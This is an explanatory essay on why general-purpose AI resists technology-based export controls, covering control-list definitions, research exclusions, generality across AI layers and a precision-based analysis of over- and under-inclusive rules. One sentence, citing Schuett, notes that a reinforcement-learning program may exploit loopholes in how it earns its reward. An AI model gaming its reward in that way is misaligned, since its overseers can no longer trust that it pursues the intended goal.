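# Why general-purpose AI resists narrow technology-based security controls

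## How security controls describe a technology

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge may leave a country. Governments first wrote them for weapons and later extended them to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. Artificial intelligence is a recent addition. A government that wants to keep sensitive AI work from its rivals needs a control line, a boundary between restricted and unrestricted work. It is an open question whether anyone can draw that line in terms of the technology itself, because so many AI methods serve both civilian and military purposes.

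In an ordinary case, a group at an American university writes a paper on how to train neural networks faster. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, a process called training. One of the researchers wants to send the draft to a partner laboratory abroad, and an official must decide whether she may. The official first checks a control list.

### Control lists

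A control list is a government's list of items, described by technical features, that need a licence to be exported. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the United States has one for weapons, under the State Department, and another for dual-use goods, under the Commerce Department. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) implements lists agreed by groups of exporting countries, and many entries on the American dual-use list have the same origin.

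The American dual-use list has ten categories, including electronics, computers and marine equipment. Each category has the same five groups: equipment, test and production machinery, materials, software, and technology. Each entry's code follows from this scheme, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, lays out in *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure*. In entry 2A226, for instance, the 2 stands for materials processing, the A stands for equipment, and a number in the two hundreds means that the item is controlled because of nuclear proliferation concerns. The entry covers valves that have a nominal size of at least 5 millimetres, have a bellows seal, and are made entirely of or lined with aluminium, an aluminium alloy, nickel, or an alloy containing more than 60 percent nickel.

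Someone can determine whether a valve is on the export control list by measuring it and checking its materials certificate, without asking what it is for. The destination does matter, because each entry refers to a chart of countries and a licence is required only for those the chart marks. Otherwise the control is purely technology-based, meaning that it depends on what a thing is or how it works, regardless of who uses it or why.

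Export control lists cover knowledge through its connection to listed items. "Technology" in export law means information, and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes the definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the international agreements behind the lists, as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". Entry 4E980, a typical case, is a single line covering technology for developing, producing or using the hardware listed in entry 4A980. So the official with the paper has to find a listed item that the paper helps someone make or use, and can't simply decide whether faster training is sensitive.

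### "Required" and "specially designed"

Almost any knowledge, even arithmetic, helps a little with some listed item, so the law has to specify how close the connection must be. The test for technology is whether it is "required", which has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, which defines terms in the American regulations, limits required technology to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the listed performance.

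The bureau gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production methods A, B and C can get it to 399 megahertz at most. A factory that adds D and E can reach 400, so only D and E are required technology. The factory also uses A, B and C to make the controlled product, but it may send them abroad without a licence under that entry because they cannot reach 400 megahertz on their own.

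D and E, however, can stay under control even if they are also useful for harmless products. The European rules on nuclear goods (European Commission, 2020) explicitly include the same principle. Knowledge falls outside the controls if it makes no special contribution to the listed performance, not because it has a civilian use.

For parts, accessories and software, the usual test is whether they are "specially designed". The American definition has two steps. The first covers an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the listed performance or function, or if it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use with a listed item. The second excludes some parts and software. It excludes screws, bolts, washers and springs, whatever they are used in, and any part or program that its maker developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product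 in mind.

A garage door opener shows how the first step works. One entry on the list covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. An opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, and someone could wire that device to a charge. But the bureau holds that the opener is not specially designed for this, because its range is short and its coding is simpler than detonation equipment usually needs. A device with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would count as specially designed.

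Under both tests, the official examines what an item contributes and how it got its properties. How a particular buyer later uses it is irrelevant. The release for general-purpose software will matter a good deal for AI, because developers often build a program without any one use in mind.

The method in the paper speeds up the training of any network, so it is fairly clearly not "peculiarly responsible" for the performance of any one listed item. SIPRI takes the same view of most basic machine-learning algorithms.

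### Catch-all controls and deemed exports

A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item if its end use or end user is forbidden. *Dual use export controls*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the European rules, gives the main triggers. An unlisted dual-use item needs authorisation if it is intended, even in part, for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as a component of military goods that left the Union without permission.

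The United States has a similar control on military end uses in China, Burma, Belarus and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security may notify an exporter that specific shipments need a licence, whatever the item, because the risk of military use is too high. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain.

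A catch-all control needs no description of the technology, but somebody has to know, or at least suspect, what the recipient intends. That may be feasible for a valve going to a named plant, but the developer of a training method usually cannot tell what all the networks trained with it will do.

An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the American export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to the foreign national's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. The release can be a conversation, an e-mail, or an inspection of equipment that reveals how it works. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly.

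At a university, a licence requirement for a technique would therefore determine which doctoral students may attend a group meeting, as well as what may be shipped abroad. European law also covers researchers, who count as exporters if they send dual-use technology abroad electronically.

### Published work and fundamental research

Ordinary science would be nearly impossible if all these controls applied to it, so the American regulations exclude several kinds of information, including published material, the results of fundamental research, the contents of patents, and the content of university catalogue courses.

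"Published" means available to the public without limits on further distribution. Even before publication, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the term to a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers, provided that the author intends to make it public if the journal accepts it. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, as do machine-ready files for producing certain firearms.

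Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or governmental secrecy. If a laboratory decides to keep a result proprietary, that result loses the exclusion and becomes subject to the regulations. A result keeps the exclusion if lawyers briefly delay publication to check for patents, or if a sponsor checks that the text does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets. The exclusion covers only the results of the research, so controlled technology that a company gives the researchers for their work remains controlled.

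The international lists have an exemption for "basic scientific research", which sounds narrower than the fundamental-research exclusion. The American regulations define such research as work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not directed mainly at a specific practical aim. This definition depends on the purpose of the work, whereas the fundamental-research exclusion depends on the openness of its results. A paper on faster training, for example, has a practical aim and fits the definition badly, but it easily fits the exclusion if its authors mean to publish.

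The American preference for openness became formal policy during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet bloc was building up its forces with American technology, some of it from universities. A National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded in 1982 that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology but that open scientific communication had contributed little to this. In 1985, the White House issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as NSDD-189, under which the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government must use classification, the formal marking of information as secret.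 The funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before it awards the grant and must review its grants periodically afterwards.

The White House (1985) announced the policy as a response to fears that efforts to stop leaks would stifle scientific exchange. In practice, an agency reads each proposal and either classifies the work or leaves it unrestricted, rather than applying a general description of sensitive technology. Taylor (2024) reports in *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls* that JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, endorsed the principle again in 2024.

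NSDD-189 offers weaker protection than it first appears to. It covers only federally funded work, and its last sentence allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. A legislature could restrict a field of unclassified research without changing the directive.

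The official can now tell the author that the draft may go to the partner if the group means to publish and the partner is a co-author or is also doing fundamental research. If a company owned the method and wanted to keep it secret, the regulations would apply, but sharing it would require a licence only where a list entry, a catch-all or another specific restriction required one. The technique is the same in both cases, and the answer depends on the plans for publication and on the partner. A government that considered faster training sensitive in itself would need to add a new control line.

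### What a new line could describe

Such a line could run around any of several parts of an AI system.

| Part | What it is | What a rule could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and architecture | The computing procedure, and the arrangement of the network that carries it out | A named method or structure |
| Training method | The procedure that adjusts the network's numbers | A named method, or a gain in speed |
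| Data | The examples from which the network learns | Subject, source or quantity |
| Computing power | The chips, and the work they do in training | Chip performance, or total arithmetic operations (FLOP) |
| Model weights | The numbers that the network has learned | Size, operations used in training, or test results |
| Finished application | A model inside a product that does a job | Purpose or user |

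These parts can be shared separately. The paper in the example contains a training method but no weights. Weights and architecture together make up a working model, as the Harvard Law Review notes, but someone who copies them may learn little about the training method. A control on one part can therefore leave the others uncontrolled. American controls have so far applied mostly to computing hardware, and Cremean describes the few on AI software as narrow. In August 2026 the regulations still mentioned 4E091, a list entry for model weights, although the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule that created the entry.

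After choosing which part of a technology to control, lawmakers still need a criterion for deciding which work is covered. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) advises them not to use the term "artificial intelligence" for this purpose. He argues that existing definitions are over-inclusive because they cover things that need no regulation, such as game-playing programs. Some are also under-inclusive. For example, if AI means a system that achieves its goals, the definition excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Schuett recommends that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce, then name the techniques, capabilities or applications that cause it.

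A technique criterion specifies a method, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. A capability threshold applies to systems above a set level of capability, which regulators can measure directly with tests or indirectly by computing power or size. An application-based criterion covers systems designed or used for a particular purpose, such as facial recognition.

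These criteria also differ in when a regulator can apply them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that a definition can rest on the data, algorithms and computing power that will go into a model, rather than on the finished model's capabilities or test results. A regulator can apply a definition based on inputs before training begins, but one based on capabilities or test results requires a model to test, which a research paper may not include.

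A rule can also start from the actor. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want laws on the most advanced AI to cover large developers, regardless of their particular models or how those models are used. Schuett separates the question of whom to regulate from that of what to regulate, which is useful for security controls. A government with a list of companies knows who must take precautions, but it still has to use technique, capability or application to identify which of their work is too sensitive to share.

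## Dual-use and general-purpose: where in AI the generality lies

A security control on an AI technique also restricts harmless work if people use the technique for both harmless and sensitive purposes. The more harmless uses the technique has, the more harmless work the control restricts. A technology is dual-use if it has at least one civilian and one military use, while a general-purpose technology has uses in almost every field.

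### Dual-use items and general-purpose technologies

A missile gyroscope is dual-use. It measures rotation, and a guidance system combines readings from two, three or four gyroscopes to track which way the missile points. The handbook of the Missile Technology Control Regime, MTCR (2017), lists ships, aircraft and oil drilling among the commercial uses. These users also need to measure rotation, but most can use a cheaper, less accurate gyroscope than a missile needs, so a control list can specify gyroscopes by their accuracy. Controlled and uncontrolled gyroscopes may look identical, but each comes with calibration records that show how steady its readings are.

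"General-purpose technology" is a term from economics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992, published in a journal in 1995) gives three characteristics of such a technology. It spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Jovanovic and Rousseau restate the second as continual improvement that keeps lowering costs for users. Electricity has all three characteristics. It went into lighting, factories and homes, became cheaper over decades, and made the refrigerator and the computer possible. It is also dual-use, because armies use it too. In practice every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but most dual-use items, such as the gyroscope, are far from general-purpose.

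Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, also appears to have the three marks, according to the OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* Part of the evidence is the OECD's patent counts for 2000 to 2023, which cover more than twenty fields and are reported in PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*. Software leads with 32,780 patents, well ahead of fields such as life and medical sciences (5,994), business solutions (5,473) and banking and finance (1,420). Patents show where inventors hope to use a technology, which is weaker evidence than actual use. The counts also don't show which part of the technology the medical and banking inventions share, and a technology-based control has to be defined around a specific part.

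### Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions

Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label is little help in judging how hard a technology is to control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replaced it with two scales to explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons and failed to limit others.

The first scale, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how differently militaries and civilians develop and deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship by its heavy guns and armour. Factory machines are harder to classify. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany struggled to separate "machinery for general use" from machinery meant for making arms, because many machines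 could do both.

The second scale, integration, measures how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets have few uses, while aircraft have many military and civilian ones.

When distinguishability is low, states need closer inspections to catch cheating. Those inspections give away more secrets when integration is high, because an inspector who visits one drone factory learns about many other drones, military and commercial. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect control to be hardest where distinguishability is low and integration is high, a combination they call the dead zone, because states will refuse any inspection close enough to verify a treaty.

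| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Ballistic missiles in the 1970s: the superpowers agreed on limits | Warships in 1922 and 1930: the naval powers agreed on limits without inspections |
| **Low distinguishability** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: negotiations failed |

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among the 24 weapons technologies they studied, but they expect it to fall into the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the source code, and a state that let inspectors read that code could expose many other systems. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix gives the same two ratings, low and high, to electricity, semiconductors, satellite positioning and high-performance computers.

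This is a forecast, and the absence of treaties on electricity or semiconductors is weak evidence for it because, as Vaynman and Volpe concede, states never had much reason to limit either technology. Politics also matters. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, but adds that talks on inspecting for biological weapons also failed over disputes about commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

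Under export controls, unlike treaties, a government checks its own exporters, so it need not admit foreign inspectors and has less to fear from espionage. Military versions are still hard to tell from civilian ones. High integration is also still a problem, though an economic one, because a licence requirement on a widespread technology burdens much of the economy.

### Generality by layer

Vaynman and Volpe rate AI as a single technology, but an AI product consists of layers that differ greatly in how general they are.

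At the bottom is the mathematical method. Most training of neural networks uses some form of gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a computer then adjusts the network's weights w again and again by the rule

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size, so each step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The rule works for any loss that has a slope, whether the errors are misread X-rays or overlooked tanks. Statisticians use the same rule to fit models that nobody would call AI.

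The next element is the architecture, the arrangement of the network, which suits certain forms of data whatever the purpose. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which works well when neighbouring values are related, as pixels are. A transformer requires only that the input can be divided into pieces. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) credit the transformer with greatly improving how efficiently developers turn data and computing power into capable models. Any field that adopts the architecture can benefit from that improvement.

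Software libraries package methods and architectures as ready-made code. A library is usually more general than any one architecture because it contains many. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) compares a library to a machine shop. Companies have commercial reasons to give libraries away, since outside programmers improve them for free, new employees already know how to use them, and users may buy related products. Some narrower libraries handle only images, but even these can be useful to anyone with a camera.

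A pretrained model is the first layer that contains the results of learning from data, and its generality depends mostly on what the data covered. A large language model can now use one set of weights to translate, write software and answer questions about medicine, whereas Flynn wrote in 2020 that each trained tool could serve only "a single, narrow purpose". Sastry and colleagues note that developers often deploy trained models either as general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, or as components of other products. Narrow models still exist, and SIPRI contrasts them with off-the-shelf models that their makers design for a wide range of applications and that may still end up in military systems. In 2020 a rule-writer could have treated training as the point where general technology became specific, but for language models that point now comes later, if at all.

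Fine-tuning, further training on a particular task, usually makes a model narrower. It makes the model better at that task and can make it worse at others.

The finished system adds sensors, controls and an interface to the model, and it usually does one job. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes a system that finds people on the ground in live drone footage. A mountain rescue team or an army might want one, but a bank would have little use for it. Like a gyroscope, such a system is dual-use but not general-purpose. Chatbots are the main exception, since the finished product can be nearly as general as the model inside it.

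### The transformer in four fields

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. It turns each piece of the input into a list of numbers and then lets every piece draw information from the others, a step called attention. For each piece i, the network computes three further lists: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output for piece i is a weighted sum of all the values:

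outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

The product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when the query of piece i matches the key of piece j. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. During training, the network learns how to compute useful queries, keys and values. The formula does not depend on what the pieces stand for.

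| Field | Pieces of input | Data and labels | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Words or parts of words | Ordinary text, in which each next word serves as the label | Give the actual next word a high probability |
| Protein structure | Amino acids, the links in a protein's chain | Protein sequences with measured shapes | Place the atoms close to their measured positions |
| Image recognition | Square patches of a picture | Pictures, each with the name of a category | Give the right category a high probability |
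| Target detection | Features from parts of a picture | Pictures with a labelled box around each object | Match the boxes and labels that people drew |

The attention step and gradient descent stay the same in all four rows, while the data, the labels and the objective change. Developers may also adapt the rest of the architecture to the field. DeepMind's protein-structure model, AlphaFold 2, has added components that keep the distances between amino acids geometrically consistent, and most transformer-based detectors first pass the picture through a conventional image network.

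Labels can matter a great deal even among civilian uses. Research on recognising vehicles has mostly sorted them by make and model, but road-safety researchers need categories such as pickup truck or minivan, because body type affects the risk of injury. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) explains that these categories cut across hundreds of makes and models, so a system trained to identify make and model can't supply the body type without an extra step that maps one to the other.

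The same paper names RT-DETR, a fast transformer-based detector, as part of a trend that makes such detectors attractive for ordinary roadside equipment. RT-DETR also appears in military research. Two recent detectors from the same family are called UAV-DETR. The *UAV-DETR* (2026) detects drones for anti-drone defence. In one test scene, it and RT-DETR located both drones without a false alarm, while many rival detectors mistook a bird for a drone. The *UAV-DETR* (2025) detects street traffic in images taken from a drone, and its developers also trained it to find rubbish, using a dataset of 772 images. A rule that restricted detection transformers for aerial use would cover both UAV-DETR detectors.

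### From everyday photographs to tanks

A harder test of generality is whether a civilian model works on a military task. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with researchers from several European defence companies. They took eight families of publicly available detectors, two of them transformer-based, trained on everyday photographs, and tested them on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. The footage showed people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks. The researchers then fine-tuned each detector on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities, and tested it again. None of the detectors was trained on the military footage.

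The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Detector | Training | Footage from the air | Footage from the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (largest version tested) | Everyday photographs | 18.7 | 29.7 |
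| RT-DETR (largest version tested) | The same, then VisDrone | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| YOLO11 (largest version) | Everyday photographs | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO11 (largest version) | The same, then VisDrone | 18.8 | 10.6 |

Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage made the detectors better at spotting people and vehicles from the air in a military setting. It also made them worse at spotting them from the ground, which is direct evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less general. The comparison between air and ground is less reliable, because all the aerial footage came from the French site and all the ground footage from the Norwegian one.

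The scores are low, and on a stricter version of the measure no detector reached 10 for small objects seen from the air. The researchers also made the task easier than a real one by merging tanks, vans and cars into one class called "vehicle", so a human would still have to judge which vehicles were a threat. Some errors mattered less than the scores suggest. In one case the detector found the tank but left the gun barrel out of its box, because it had not learned that vehicles can have barrels.

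Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. They did not train on any, so their study measures a gap but not how much military data it would take to close it. Evidence from civilian drones suggests that adaptation can take fairly little training once suitable images exist. The basic detector in *DroneFINE* (2026) mistook rubbish skips for cars in images taken from above. After parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, it matched detectors that had been trained on aerial images at large scale. The person-finding drone system needed only 6,471 training images. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary YOLO detectors were effective at military surveillance from drones.

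RT-DETR is therefore a general-purpose architecture, and restricting it would restrict traffic monitoring and litter collection along with target detection. But an army with only RT-DETR would have a mediocre target detector. It would also need labelled military footage, which is scarce, and only the project's partners have access to the footage in this study.

### A method made for radar

Some AI methods are specific to one sensor and one task. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves, and it works at night and through cloud. Civilians use it to map floods and sea ice, but recognising individual types of vehicle in such images is mainly of military interest. A model trained specifically for that task has few civilian uses, so a rule could restrict it with little effect on anyone else.

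However, a general model may do the job just as well as a specialised one. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) compared SARATR-X, a network pretrained on radar images, with ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs. The researchers fine-tuned both to recognise vehicles, then tested them on scenes unlike those in the training images. SARATR-X identified 16.8 percent of the vehicles correctly, about 6 percentage points less than ConvNeXt.

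Part of the reason is that networks learn to recognise a vehicle by the ground around it, which stops working when the scene changes. In MSTAR, a standard set of military radar images, a network shown only the background can identify the vehicle about 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The paper suggests that SARATR-X may have learned too much about terrain from training on radar images. But ConvNeXt still beat SARATR-X, by 30.8 to 26.1 percent, even when the researchers hid the background.

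This comparison used one radar model and one fine-tuning recipe, with images enlarged from a smaller size than SARATR-X normally handles. Neither network did well, and a better radar model might beat both. Still, the result casts doubt on whether banning the specialised model would hold back a rival who has the general one. General models are entering the field in other ways too. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) pairs the radar images with captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank", so that a model built for language and pictures can learn to describe them. Other sensor-specific techniques, such as processing the raw signals of a particular military radar, may have no general substitute, and regulators could describe those on a control list much as they describe gyroscopes.

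### How much of the claim survives

The claim that "AI methods serve nearly every application" is almost literally true of gradient descent, the transformer and the main software libraries. It has also become true of the largest language models since Flynn wrote in 2020. It is false for most fine-tuned models and finished systems outside language, and for a few methods tied to a particular sensor.

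Even where the claim is true, a method can serve an application without being enough for it. The best detector in the military test used a thoroughly general architecture and still scored below 30. A state that wants to slow a rival's target detection therefore has something specific to protect, but almost all of it is in the data and the trained weights, not the method. The paper on faster training belongs to the most general layer.

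## The argument that every line is too narrow or too broad

Suppose a government wants to keep papers like the one on faster training from a rival, and asks its lawyers for a list entry. They could write "methods of training neural networks", which would cover most of the field, including programs that read X-rays. Or they could describe the paper's method in detail, in which case the rival could train its networks some other way. The argument that every technology-based control on AI runs into this problem has four premises:

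1. Sensitive and harmless applications use the same AI methods.
2. A technology-based control may refer only to features of the method, not to who uses it or for what.
3. Work is sensitive because of its use or its power, not because of its method.
4. Technical conditions that narrow the line either leave out most of the sensitive work or fail because developers can switch to a substitute.

The conclusion is that every technology-based line is either trivially narrow or sweepingly broad. A line around a whole method restricts harmless work along with sensitive work, because no technical feature separates the two. The drafter can add technical conditions to exclude harmless work, but those conditions also exclude sensitive work.

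Several writers have made parts of this argument. Schuett finds that a definition built on one technique is too narrow, because no single technique causes all the relevant risks, and that a definition listing many techniques would probably be too broad. Aitel, in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, argues that the more generally useful a technology is, the less a control on one of its uses achieves. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that people can repurpose a general-purpose model in many fields, so a rule aimed at the model may miss the places where risk arises.

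American officials have considered both very broad and very narrow controls. In 2018 the Commerce Department listed "neural networks and deep learning" among the technologies it might control, according to C4ISRNET's *To maintain tech edge, US seeks export controls on AI* (2018). In January 2020 it controlled one narrow kind of software for analysing aerial images.

### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

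Any general rule will sometimes miss its purpose. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, and age is a rough stand-in for responsibility. It is over-inclusive because it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule has both faults, since it excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits a bear. Security controls can likewise be over-inclusive, restricting harmless work, or under-inclusive, leaving sensitive work unrestricted.

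Schauer, who developed this theory in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), doesn't treat such misfits as a reason to give up rules. In his account, a rule exists only where officials follow it even when it gives the wrong result in a particular case. If they may depart from it whenever that happens, they have only a rule of thumb. A police officer who may fine anyone driving above 55 miles an hour has little to decide except how fast the car was going. An officer with orders to "ensure safe driving" has to judge every case, which gives her much more power and makes her decisions much harder for drivers to predict.

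Some misfit is therefore normal in any rule. The argument about AI needs the stronger claim that the misfit is bad enough to make any technology-based line worthless. Age works as a stand-in for responsible driving because the two correlate fairly well. The argument succeeds only if no feature of an AI method correlates about as well with sensitivity.

A government can also name individual items instead of describing the technology. The Commerce Department did this in its letter to Anthropic, which named the company's Mythos and Fable models, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. In Schauer's terms, this is closer to a command than to a rule, because it doesn't define a class of things that could turn out too broad or too narrow. But the government must issue a new command for each new model, and it can name only things it already knows about, so it can't name a paper that no official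 has read.

### The argument as a sorting problem

It is possible to state the argument in numbers. Suppose a field produces S sensitive papers and B harmless ones. A control line catches a share r of the sensitive papers, called its recall, and a share f of the harmless ones. Among the papers it catches, the ratio of sensitive to harmless is

rS / fB = (S / B) × (r / f)

The left-hand side is the posterior odds that a caught paper is sensitive. S/B is the prior odds that any paper in the field is sensitive. The fraction r/f measures how well the line separates sensitive papers from the rest, and a value of 1 means the line does no better than choosing papers at random.

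When sensitive and harmless work use the same methods, a line around a method has an r/f close to 1. Premise 4 then amounts to the claim that any technical condition strict enough to make f small also makes r small.

Suppose a field has 10,000 papers, of which 100 are sensitive. The prior odds that a paper is sensitive are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Precision is the share of caught papers that are sensitive.

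| Control line | Sensitive papers caught | Harmless papers caught | r | f | r/f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uses neural networks" | 95 | 7,920 | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| A very specific entry | 3 | 5 | 3% | 0.05% | 59 | 37.5% |
| A line between the two | 80 | 198 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 29% |

The neural-network line catches 8,015 papers. A random selection of that size would include about 80 sensitive papers on average, so the line catches only 15 more than chance would. The very specific entry has the best precision of the three but misses 97 of the 100 sensitive papers.

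The line separates the two kinds of paper well, but it still catches more harmless papers than sensitive ones because sensitive papers are rare in this example. The same would happen with any rare target, however specialised the technology. To reach a precision of 90 percent at the same recall, the line could catch at most 8 of the 9,900 harmless papers. Low precision alone is therefore weak evidence that a technology is too general to control.

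### What would justify each line

Whether a precision of 29 percent is good enough depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Let h be the harm averted by restricting one sensitive paper, divided by the harm done by restricting one harmless paper. A line is better than no line if h is larger than the number of harmless papers restricted for each sensitive one. That number is 1.7 for the very specific entry, 2.5 for the middle line, and 83 for the neural-network line.

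A line that is better than nothing may still be worse than another line. Moving from the middle line to the neural-network line catches 15 more sensitive papers and 7,722 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if h exceeds about 515. The middle line is the best of the three for any h between about 2.5 and 515. Without it, the neural-network line would be the better of the other two once h passed 86.

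The argument is therefore that nothing like the middle line exists. A government that accepts this and thinks the stakes are high has a reason to choose the broad line, even though it would also restrict harmless technology.

The calculation assumes that catching each sensitive paper prevents the same amount of harm, but withholding 3 papers may prevent none if a rival can learn the same things from the other 97. It also assumes that restricting each harmless paper does the same amount of damage, but a field may stop functioning if four papers in five need a licence.

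American law requires a similar weighing. According to Cremean, before the government controls an emerging technology, it must consider whether other countries are developing it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. A control prevents less harm if the technology is available elsewhere or enforcement is poor, and any damage to domestic research counts against it. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few.

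### Do all AI methods serve every use?

Gradient descent and the transformer are used for both sensitive and harmless work, but other layers are more specific, especially training data. SIPRI points out that developers label and structure data with a goal in mind, so a data set often indicates the model's purpose. Many arms producers also collect or commission their own data, which makes it easier to decide whether the resulting software is specially designed for a weapon. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes one such data set, Zhousidun, which was created in China to train a detector that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

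A list entry for labelled images of warship radars would have a very high r/f, since hardly anyone needs them for non-military purposes. According to Flynn, the American munitions list already covers data needed to turn a general algorithm into a militarily relevant system. The argument fails at premise 1 for this kind of data, but it still applies to the methods and to general-purpose models. SIPRI expects that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

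A method itself can also be sensitive, contrary to premise 3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would restrict methods for training a model on scattered computers. The treaty would have inspectors monitor large computing centres, and these methods would let a developer avoid those centres, whatever the model was for. But a company might want the same method to use spare chips in several cities, so restricting it would still block some harmless work.

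Schuett gives another example, reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks because a program may exploit loopholes in how it earns its reward. Those risks are a reason for safety rules, but a weak reason to keep the method from a rival. Premise 3 holds in most cases. Gupta and Reddie's proposed definition of AI weaponisation has the same two parts, covering systems that someone intentionally uses to cause harm and systems that are immediately capable of causing it.

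### Performance parameters and substitutes

A technology-based control can specify a level of performance, as it can for gyroscopes, as well as naming a method. Aitel considers it best practice to specify a number, because that leaves exporters no room for interpretation. His example is a rule that allows exports of a chip made at 15 nanometres but forbids exports of one made at 7. An entry for training methods could specify how much computing power a method saves. Such a line would track how powerful a method is without mentioning the user, so premise 2 is less restrictive than it seems.

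However, a numerical performance limit can separate sensitive from harmless work only if sensitive uses need higher performance. This is true of gyroscopes but not of image recognition. A hospital and an army want the same accuracy from an image recognition system, so a limit on accuracy would restrict both. Likewise, the computing power saved by a faster training method is as useful to a drug company as to a weapons laboratory.

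Companies also know exactly what they need to stay below when a rule sets a numerical limit. After the United States restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified versions there that complied with the rule. A year later, the Commerce Department restricted those too. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the research institute LawAI, cites this as an example of how quickly an agency can update a rule when it wants to.

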